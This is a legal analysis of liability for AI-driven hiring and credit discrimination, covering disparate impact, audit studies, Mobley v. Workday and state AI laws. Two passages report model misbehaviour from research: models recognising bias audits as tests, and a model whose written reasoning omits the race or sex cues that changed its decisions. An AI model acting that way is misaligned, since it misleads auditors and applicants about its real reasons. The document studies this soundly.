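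### A ratio of 0.70

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the model selects 200 men and 140 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under these guidelines, agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.80) of the rate for the group selected most often. This is a rule of thumb for enforcement, and an employer can win with a lower ratio or lose with a higher one.

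Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. According to Bains, they typically look for a probability below 5%. If the model had no tendency to favour either sex, both groups would share the overall rate of 34%, and the standard error of the difference between them would be √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 3 percentage points. The actual difference is 12 points, or four standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 such pools.

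Now suppose the vendor rewrites the prompt, or the developer replaces the model, and another 500 men and 500 women apply. The model advances 200 men and 180 women. The ratio is 0.90 and the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so neither test indicates a problem. At a company with ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the difference would be about four standard errors, so a very large employer can satisfy the four-fifths guideline and still have a disparity that chance does not explain.

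### Which practice, and whose records

A court that combines the two rounds would find that the model advanced 400 of 1,000 men and 320 of 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is then exactly 0.80, which is not below the guideline, but the difference between them is 3.7 standard errors. The result depends on whether the court treats the "particular employment practice" as the first version of the tool, the second, or the employer's use of the tool all year.

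The statute allows a court to treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A rejected woman could argue that the model, the prompt and the cut-off score cannot be separated. The employer could answer that rerunning the applications with one element changed would separate them. But this rerun is possible only if the developer still offers the old model and somebody kept the old prompt.

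The most sensible choice is the combination that decided the applicant's own case. Otherwise an employer could obscure a large disparity in one month by averaging it with a smaller one from another month. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) supports this by analogy. The Supreme Court held that an employer could not use balanced final promotions to excuse a test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates.

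Employers may also say that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people received an AI system's recommendations while choosing between job candidates. They followed the system's biases unless the biases were obvious. A recruiter's approval therefore doesn't show that the model had no effect.

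The evidence is split among the employer, the vendor and the developer. The employer knows whom it interviewed, and often the applicants' sex and race if they volunteered them. The vendor is more likely to have the prompts, and the developer knows when it changed the model. An applicant starts with only a rejection email, and she would need dated records from all three to trace the 0.70 to its cause.

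An applicant who sues can demand records, but some may stay secret. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, reports a May 2026 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about a vendor's screening software. The magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests a company prepared at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed. Applicants may therefore have to pay an expert to repeat an analysis the company already has.

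Regulators may also soon have less data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have reported the sex and race of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. In July, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports group employees into ten broad job categories and leave out applicants, so they would not have revealed the 0.70. But they could help an investigator decide which employers to examine.

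### Justifying the ranking and finding an alternative

If the applicant proves disparate impact, the employer has to justify the ranking. Under the Uniform Guidelines, it would normally validate the tool, for example by showing that people with higher scores later do better at the job. Job performance, like loan defaults, takes time to observe, so the developer may have retired the tested version before the results are available. An employer that hires 20 people also has only 20 results, and none for applicants rejected because of their ranking.

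The employer could instead try to show that the model assesses skills the job requires. An expert can compare the questions on a written test with the job, but the model's criteria may not be visible. Prompting the model to score applicants on five listed skills would help if the employer can show that the scores reflect those skills.

At the third step, general-purpose models may help applicants. Replacing a written test used to take months, but a vendor can try 50 prompts in an afternoon. If one prompt raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.90 and identifies good workers equally well, the employer will struggle to explain why it kept the old prompt. The applicant still has to prove that the new prompt is equally effective, which requires the same job-performance data that the employer lacks.

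The employer cannot simply advance the next 40 women, because the 1991 amendments prohibit adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. The Court held that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it takes such a step. But it added that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Comparing prompts on old applications before opening a vacancy is therefore much less risky than rerunning 1,000 live applications because of who came out on top.

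### What résumé audits have found

Researchers usually test models with paired applications that are identical except for signs of race or sex, such as the name. An early example, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions to test models that match documents by similarity. The models favored names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases, but women's names in only 11.1%.

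Later studies of chat models often found the opposite. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and asked whether to interview each candidate. With a simple prompt, there was almost no gap in interview rates by race or gender. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For three leading commercial models, asking for reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

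*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) shows the change over time most clearly. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, matched to real entry-level vacancies, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white-associated names than for Black-associated names. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black-associated names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

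Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the models answered yes for 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 percentage points. In the rankings, list order mattered about as much as any demographic difference, and being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place on average.

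At least one recent study did find a gender gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, in both recruiter roles tested. But besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in how they described the candidate, with words such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men, and this wording accounted for a good part of the gap. Race differences varied more between models.

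These studies measure different things, so a pay gap in one does not contradict an interview gap in another. Still, their results differ too much to assume that language models discriminate against the same groups that human recruiters have. The best evidence on the newest models suggests that names alone make little difference to simple hiring decisions, but Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles for each field and mostly switched off the models' reasoning.

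### Why a developer's benchmark is not enough

A developer could run such an audit and publish an excellent score, but an employer could not tell from that score whether its own ranking is lawful. This is mainly because a paired audit holds everything except identity equal, while real applicants differ in other ways too. If a model marks down career breaks, and more women than men in the pool have taken one, it can score paired résumés equally and still produce the 0.70. Disparate impact law is meant to address neutral criteria like this one.

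The employer also adds material that the developer never saw and cannot test in advance, such as the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and tested six models that anyone can download. Advertisements with "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores. The main cause was an explicit label stating who the candidate was, which most résumés lack, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

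Whether a gap in selection rates takes the ratio below four-fifths also depends on how selective the hiring is. A gap of 3 percentage points does so only if the favoured group's selection rate is under 15%, while a gap of 12 points does so at any rate under 60%. A developer that reports a 3-point gap cannot say whether a customer will fall below the guideline without knowing what share of applicants the customer interviews.

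Models can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one application under different names, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually identified it as a test for bias. The models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just be a response to identical text. Either way, the result doesn't show how they rank applicants whose résumés differ. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests".

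The employer's own figures show a gap between men's and women's rankings but not its cause, which may be that the men who applied had more relevant experience. To test this, the employer can rerun its real applications with the names and pronouns swapped. If the applications with men's names still rank higher, the model is responding to sex. If the men's applications rank higher even under women's names, something else in the résumés is responsible, and the employer has to ask whether it matters for the job.

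### New York City's bias audits

Unlike Title VII, New York City's Local Law 144 depends on a definition of the technology it covers. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the beginning of that definition, which covers "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" or AI. The process must also issue a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces discretionary employment decisions.

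A general-purpose model that ranks 1,000 applicants easily meets the first half. The second half is easier to avoid, because under the city's rules a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes the ranking as one factor among several may therefore fall outside the law. An employer whose model writes a paragraph about each applicant and gives no score may also fall outside it, even if recruiters read little else.

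For tools that meet the definition, the auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, much as in the example above. The law sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although it would be giving evidence to anyone who wants to sue under Title VII. In some circumstances the audit may also use other employers' data, which raises the problem with benchmarks again. An audit can be up to a year old, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

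The state comptroller's review of enforcement covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found far more potential problems than the city had. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". According to a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

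### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Employers generally have no such duty. Under Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

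A lender that uses a scorecard can easily give the reasons for a decision, because it can see which inputs lowered the applicant's score the most. A language model can turn "debt ratio: minus 40" into a clear sentence without creating a legal problem, provided someone checks that the sentence doesn't add another reason.

If a language model makes the decision and then explains it, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its interview decision when the researchers changed only the signs of race or sex. The model never mentioned either in its written reasoning. The experiment was about hiring, but a bank has no obvious reason to expect a model to explain loan decisions more accurately.

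A lender can test its explanation for a denial to some extent. If the denial letter says that income was too low, the lender can raise the income in a copy of the file and run the model several times, since its answers vary. If the model still rejects the application, the denial probably had another reason. If the model approves it, income mattered, though something the letter left out may have mattered more. Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender need not understand the model's internal workings. But the regulation has no exception for lenders that don't know which factors counted.

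An explanation written by a language model can therefore satisfy the duty only if the lender has independent evidence that the explanation is accurate. The safest design is the one from the previous section, in which the model extracts figures from the file and a scorecard makes the decision. The lender would still have to check the extracted figures, because "two late payments" is an inaccurate reason if the applicant never paid late.

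### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate impact cases (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The stated policy was to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025, without taking public comment, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

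For credit, the CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove the "effects test" from Regulation B and to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The Act does not provide for these claims as explicitly as Title VII has since Congress amended it in 1991, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows them. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the CFPB's view would not settle the question. The proposal did not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which is in the Act itself.

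For employment, the main document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional and that Title VII has to be read much more narrowly. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

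On this reading, the employer with the 0.70 ratio would face little legal risk, because ranking résumés against a job description is clearly rational, even if nobody has checked that the ranking predicts good work.

The EEOC has since rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These are apparently the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. If they were rescinded, courts could still compare selection rates, but employers would lose the best-known official benchmark.

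### The claims that remain

The June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC first, but can sue after the agency closes the charge. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which a different statute covers.

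Private suits are a weaker threat than this may suggest. A worker who wins on disparate impact alone can get back pay and a court order but not compensatory or punitive damages, and the statistical evidence costs money. Group actions make suing worthwhile, and they are well suited to cases where a model ranks thousands of people by the same method.

State law varies. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and, since January 2026, has required them to tell applicants when they use it. The state proposed detailed rules for these notices in May and withdrew them in June. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply anti-discrimination law to automated systems that make or facilitate employment decisions, and agencies may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Connecticut has passed a law that prevents employers from blaming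 the technology as a defense, though courts may consider testing. Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination with AI. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect.

The California and Connecticut approach gives employers a reason to look for disparities. A company that is liable only for intentional discrimination may prefer not to measure them.

### The dispute over the doctrine

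Critics of disparate impact think it pushes employers towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears lawsuits will watch the racial totals and adjust its practices until the totals look right. It cites *Ricci*, in which New Haven threw out valid exam results because it feared such a lawsuit. The Office would keep unequal results as evidence, but only to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

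Language models make part of this worry more realistic, because an employer that can try 50 prompts in an afternoon can choose the one with the most convenient totals, whether or not it finds the best workers. The requirement that an alternative be equally effective guards against this only if someone measures effectiveness.

Defenders of disparate-impact liability answer that a test of intent would miss most algorithmic discrimination. Bains argues that few people design AI systems to discriminate, and that the systems are often too secret or complex for an outsider to discover how they treat people. He adds that employers can generally keep a practice if they have good business reasons for it. He says the doctrine has little to do with quotas because it helps employers find qualified people whom an arbitrary criterion would exclude.

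Defenders have the better argument about Title VII as written, because Congress put the three steps into the statute and did not mention intent in any of them. The constitutional objection is more serious, and the Supreme Court has so far avoided deciding it. The choice between the two readings matters for general-purpose models. If the law requires a strong inference of intent, an employer that buys a popular model, writes a neutral prompt and never looks at the results will almost always escape liability.

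The doctrine also protects more people than the political argument implies. *Griggs* referred to preferences for "any group, minority or majority", and the Office of Legal Counsel itself insists that both kinds of group can bring impact claims. Several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black and female candidates. A white man rejected by such a model would have the same difficulty proving discrimination as anyone else, because nobody at the company intended the bias and only the company's records could show it.

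## Whether the employer, the vendor or the model developer answers for discrimination

Title VII puts the duty not to discriminate on the employer, which keeps that duty even if it hires another company to do the work. Whether a rejected applicant can also sue the vendor or the developer depends on which parties each statute covers.

### The parties that discrimination statutes cover

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination in employment apply mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions. The term "employer" covers a business with at least 15 employees (20 under the age law) and "any agent" of that business. An employment agency is one that regularly finds workers for employers. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, whom Regulation B defines as those who regularly participate in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business.

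On its face, the developer of a general-purpose model is not the applicant's employer, an employment agency or a creditor. It employs its own staff but not the applicants its customers reject, it does not recruit workers for others, and it lends no money. The definition of a creditor might cover a vendor whose software approves or refuses loans, because that vendor arguably participates in credit decisions regularly. The definition fits much less well for a developer that sells general access to a model and may not know that any of its customers are lenders.

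The word "agent" could extend employment discrimination law beyond the employer. The leading case on whether that term covers AI vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for northern California.

### Mobley's claims

Workday sells human resources software, including a platform on which employers collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every employer rejected him. One job had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

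Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was a party the statutes cover, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He then amended it to argue that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer" that interfered with his access to jobs.

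No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far have mostly decided which claims the applicants may bring and whether they may bring them together. For those purposes, Judge Rita Lin has largely had to assume that their allegations are true.

### The July 2024 ruling on agents

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Workday had argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong anyway, because the statutes prohibit employers from discriminating and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Some federal appeals courts had already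 held that an outside company can be liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are clearly such functions.

Lin considered it irrelevant that software did the work. She relied on *Spirt*, a 1982 case in which a company ran an employer's retirement plan using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The appeals court held the company liable because the employer had delegated that function to it, without considering how the company did the calculations. Lin reasoned that if software were treated differently, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

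She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers using it do not know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know for a claim of intentional discrimination to succeed. It appeared to Lin that, without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

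Lin then ruled out agency for vendors whose tools take no part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, because they recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

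Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, although the EEOC had supported it in a brief described in Bloomberg Government's *Workday Should Face AI Bias Claims by Job Seeker EEOC Argues* (2024). An employment agency has to find candidates, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself before he dealt with Workday. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about an unequal effect does not amount to intending it. She did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

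### A collective of applicants over 40

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. This was a preliminary step with a low bar, close to asking whether it was plausible that the applicants were in a similar position. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, an applicant has to meet three conditions:

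1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

One of Workday's tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, but Lin thought a "low" label could count as denying a recommendation. On this view, a vendor can take part in a hiring decision without making the final rejection. She left the parties to work out whether anything less than "strong" would count.

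The collective excludes applicants whom Workday's software screened only by criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday then did no more than a spreadsheet would.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in this period, so the invitation might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the definition would narrow the group, and that the large number of people who may have been wronged was no reason not to inform them. In July 2025 she added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

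### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that position. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed some claims under California law and one applicant's disability claim, but gave the applicants until 27 March to correct them. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the effect as "not much, carry on". That is fair for the case as a whole, though a win for Workday on the age law would have ended the age claim. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age-law ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

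The ruling of 22 June 2026 matters more for developers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed the corrected claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, which was enough to connect the claims to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also held that Workday's liability as an agent does not depend on whether its customers are liable. She followed *Raines* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the Act regulates.

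The applicants also argued that Workday was a direct employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. Lin struck out this theory because the applicants did not have permission to add it.

On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

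This last point would damage the applicants' case if the selection rates were the same in both groups, but Workday is describing declarations by people who joined a lawsuit over rejections, so one would expect them to report rejections from both groups. A more serious difficulty for the applicants is that their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when identifying whom to notify, and a similar substitute might work for the statistics. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

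### Following the delegated function

Lin asks what function the employer delegated and to whom. The employer in the earlier example had 1,000 applicants and a selection ratio of 0.70 for women.

If an employer buys a finished screening product that rejects 660 applicants and passes on the rest, it has delegated to the vendor the function of choosing whom to interview. Mobley alleges something close to this. Under Lin's reasoning, the vendor is an agent, even if a recruiter approves each recommendation, as long as the product takes part in the decision. An employer that sets every criterion itself, such as a nursing licence and three years' experience, has delegated much less.

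If the vendor's product is a wrapper around a general-purpose model, the vendor writes a prompt, sends each résumé to the developer's servers and shows the employer a score. The employer has still delegated the choice to the vendor, which promised to make it. In *Spirt*, the company that ran the retirement plan would have been just as responsible if it had bought its mortality tables from someone else.

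Whether the vendor has in turn delegated the function to the developer depends partly on the prompt. If the prompt includes a detailed scoring rubric, the vendor sets the criteria and the model applies them, somewhat as a spreadsheet would. If the prompt only asks for the best candidates, the model also supplies the criteria, and nobody at the vendor may know what they are. The model then performs the function that distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. But the developer agreed only to provide text in answer to prompts, and it may not know that anyone is hiring. It would be odd to call a company that compiled mortality tables an agent of every employer whose pensions they affected, and the developer is in a similar position.

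In the last arrangement, there is no vendor. The employer pastes 1,000 résumés into a chatbot, or sends them through the developer's programming interface, and asks for the top 340. If anyone besides the employer performs the hiring function, it is the developer, whose model reads and ranks the applications. Lin's test fits this arrangement least well. The output could be identical to a screening product's, so a test based only on function would make the developer an agent. Yet the developer never offered to screen applicants, whereas Workday advertised that its software could move candidates forward automatically. Under such a test, the developer's status would also depend on how each customer worded its prompt, which the developer does not see beforehand.

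A developer that sells its own recruiting assistant is much easier to classify. It has offered to perform the hiring function, so it is a vendor for that product, whatever its status as developer of the underlying model. By contrast, a developer that publishes an open-weight model performs no function for the employer that downloads it.

### Arguments for and against reaching the developer

The best argument for holding the developer liable extends Lin's hypothetical from the vendor to the developer. Suppose a developer learns that a new version of its model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, and releases it without telling anyone. The vendor and the employer do not know, so neither intends to discriminate. If the developer is not an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, and the developer has no duty under these statutes to correct the fault, even though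 it could do so for every customer at once. Lin also noted that Workday's customers did not appear to control its tools closely, so suing Workday would not merely duplicate a suit against them. Customers have even less control over a developer's model.

Disparate impact law narrows this gap because the employer can be liable without knowing the cause. The gap would widen if courts adopted the Justice Department's reading of Title VII.

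However, an agent in ordinary law agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. A developer that sells the same access to hospitals, students and game studios has made no such agreement with an employer. Judge Lin relied on the delegated function rather than this definition, but an appeals court might insist on it. If so, the employer's lack of control, which helped Mobley against Workday, would weaken the next applicant's case.

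A developer would also struggle to comply, because it lacks the employer's selection rates and cannot show that a ranking is related to a job it knows nothing about. If it were liable, it might do no more than ban hiring uses in its terms of service, which would do little for applicants whose employers ignored the ban.

The argument against liability is stronger for a developer that sells only general access to its model. It weakens quickly once the developer advertises the model for hiring, helps a customer build a screening tool, or learns of a specific bias and conceals it.

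### Aiding and abetting under state law

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also prohibits "any person" from aiding or abetting discrimination. New York and New Jersey have similar provisions. This wording seems to solve the problem of coverage, since a developer need not be an employer or an agent to be a person. (Lin assumed that the California provision applied to a company like Workday, but did not decide it.)

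The applicant then faces a difficult burden of proof. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out three requirements: the employer must have discriminated, the other party must have known that the employer's conduct broke the law, and the other party must have given the employer substantial assistance or encouragement. Mobley's claim failed because he did not allege that any specific employer had discriminated or that Workday knew of it.

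A developer will usually know less than Workday did. Knowing that language models can be biased is not the same as knowing that a particular employer is breaking the law. Even a letter from an applicant's lawyer reporting a ratio of 0.70 might not be enough to establish that knowledge, because the employer could have a good justification for the ranking. The theory would be more realistic if the developer kept supplying the same tailored service for the same vacancies after a court had ruled against the employer.

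The June 2026 ruling offers applicants a better route in California, because a claim against an agent for its own conduct does not require this knowledge. Several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, so applicants could easily allege the same connection to California that Lin accepted for Workday. They would still have to show that the developer was acting on the employer's behalf.

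### Kistler v. Eightfold and the law on consumer reports

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, have sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI without alleging discrimination. Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job. In the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the applicants' lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice argue that each score is part of a consumer report, like the reports that credit bureaus sell.

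Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, partly because it feared that errors in secret files could keep people out of jobs. The Act's broad definition of a consumer report includes information on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if a business expects to use it in employment decisions. A consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to others. It must make certain disclosures, obtain certifications from employers, and let people see and dispute what it reports about them.

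The complaint alleges that Eightfold did none of this, although it combined applications with data from outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub and ran the result through its own large language model. Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information provided by consumers, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. As in the Workday dispute, the company describes itself as a supplier of tools, while its opponents describe it as a participant in hiring.

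This theory avoids most of the problems of proof in a discrimination case, because the applicants do not have to compare selection rates, identify a protected group or show that the score was biased. They have to show that Eightfold produced reports that the law covers and denied them the rights that come with those reports. But the law protects them less than discrimination law would, since an agency can comply fully and still sell scores that rank women lower, as long as applicants can inspect and correct the underlying information.

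The theory is also hard to apply to a developer that sells only general access. If an employer pastes a résumé into a chatbot and asks for a score, the model evaluates information about a person, but the employer supplied that information and the developer is not in the business of supplying reports on people. The case is closer if the employer asks the chatbot to search the web for each applicant and describe the applicant's character, because the answer might closely resemble the files that worried Congress in 1970. Even then, the definition of a consumer reporting agency depends on the company's purpose, and a general-purpose developer can argue, as it would under medical device law, that supplying such reports was never its purpose.

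### Colorado's attempt to give the developer its own duties

Colorado tried to avoid these arguments about old definitions by naming the developer in a new statute. Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

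A developer had to give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data, limitations and testing. If it found that the system had caused discrimination, it had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell people it was using AI. After an unfavourable decision, it had to give the person reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so an applicant like Mobley could not have sued under it.

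The text's definition of a high-risk system excluded technology that answers questions and makes recommendations in natural language, such as a general-purpose chatbot, provided that an acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion did not apply if the chatbot, once deployed, was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An employer that had a chatbot choose whom to interview would therefore have been using a high-risk system.

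The developer's position was less clear. Colorado's law gave developers a duty of care, but only for risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of the system, so the scope of the duty depended largely on what the developer said its model was for. A developer whose contract ruled out hiring could have argued that it owed no duty when an employer used its chatbot to rank 1,000 applicants, even though that use made the chatbot high-risk. A vendor that sold a screening product built on the same model could not have argued this.

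The law was due to take effect at the end of June 2026. Earlier that year xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The legislature replaced the law with a narrower one before the effective date, so no developer had to comply with the 2024 duties, and no court applied them to a general-purpose model.

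## Chatbots as defective products in United States courts

Colorado's legislature named developers in a new statute because anti-discrimination law did not clearly cover them. Product liability law applies to whoever makes and sells the product that injures someone, so a developer that sells its own chatbot is an obvious defendant. It is less clear whether a chatbot is a "product", and the answer can vary by state because state judges have made most of this law.

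### Negligence, strict liability and defects

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the seller pays if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the seller was careful. American courts adopted strict liability widely from the 1960s, reasoning that buyers cannot inspect a factory and that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries among their customers through prices.

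Courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit that departs from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle.
- A design defect is present in every unit, such as a fuel tank that ruptures in ordinary collisions.
- A warning defect is the lack of a warning or instruction that would have made the product reasonably safe.

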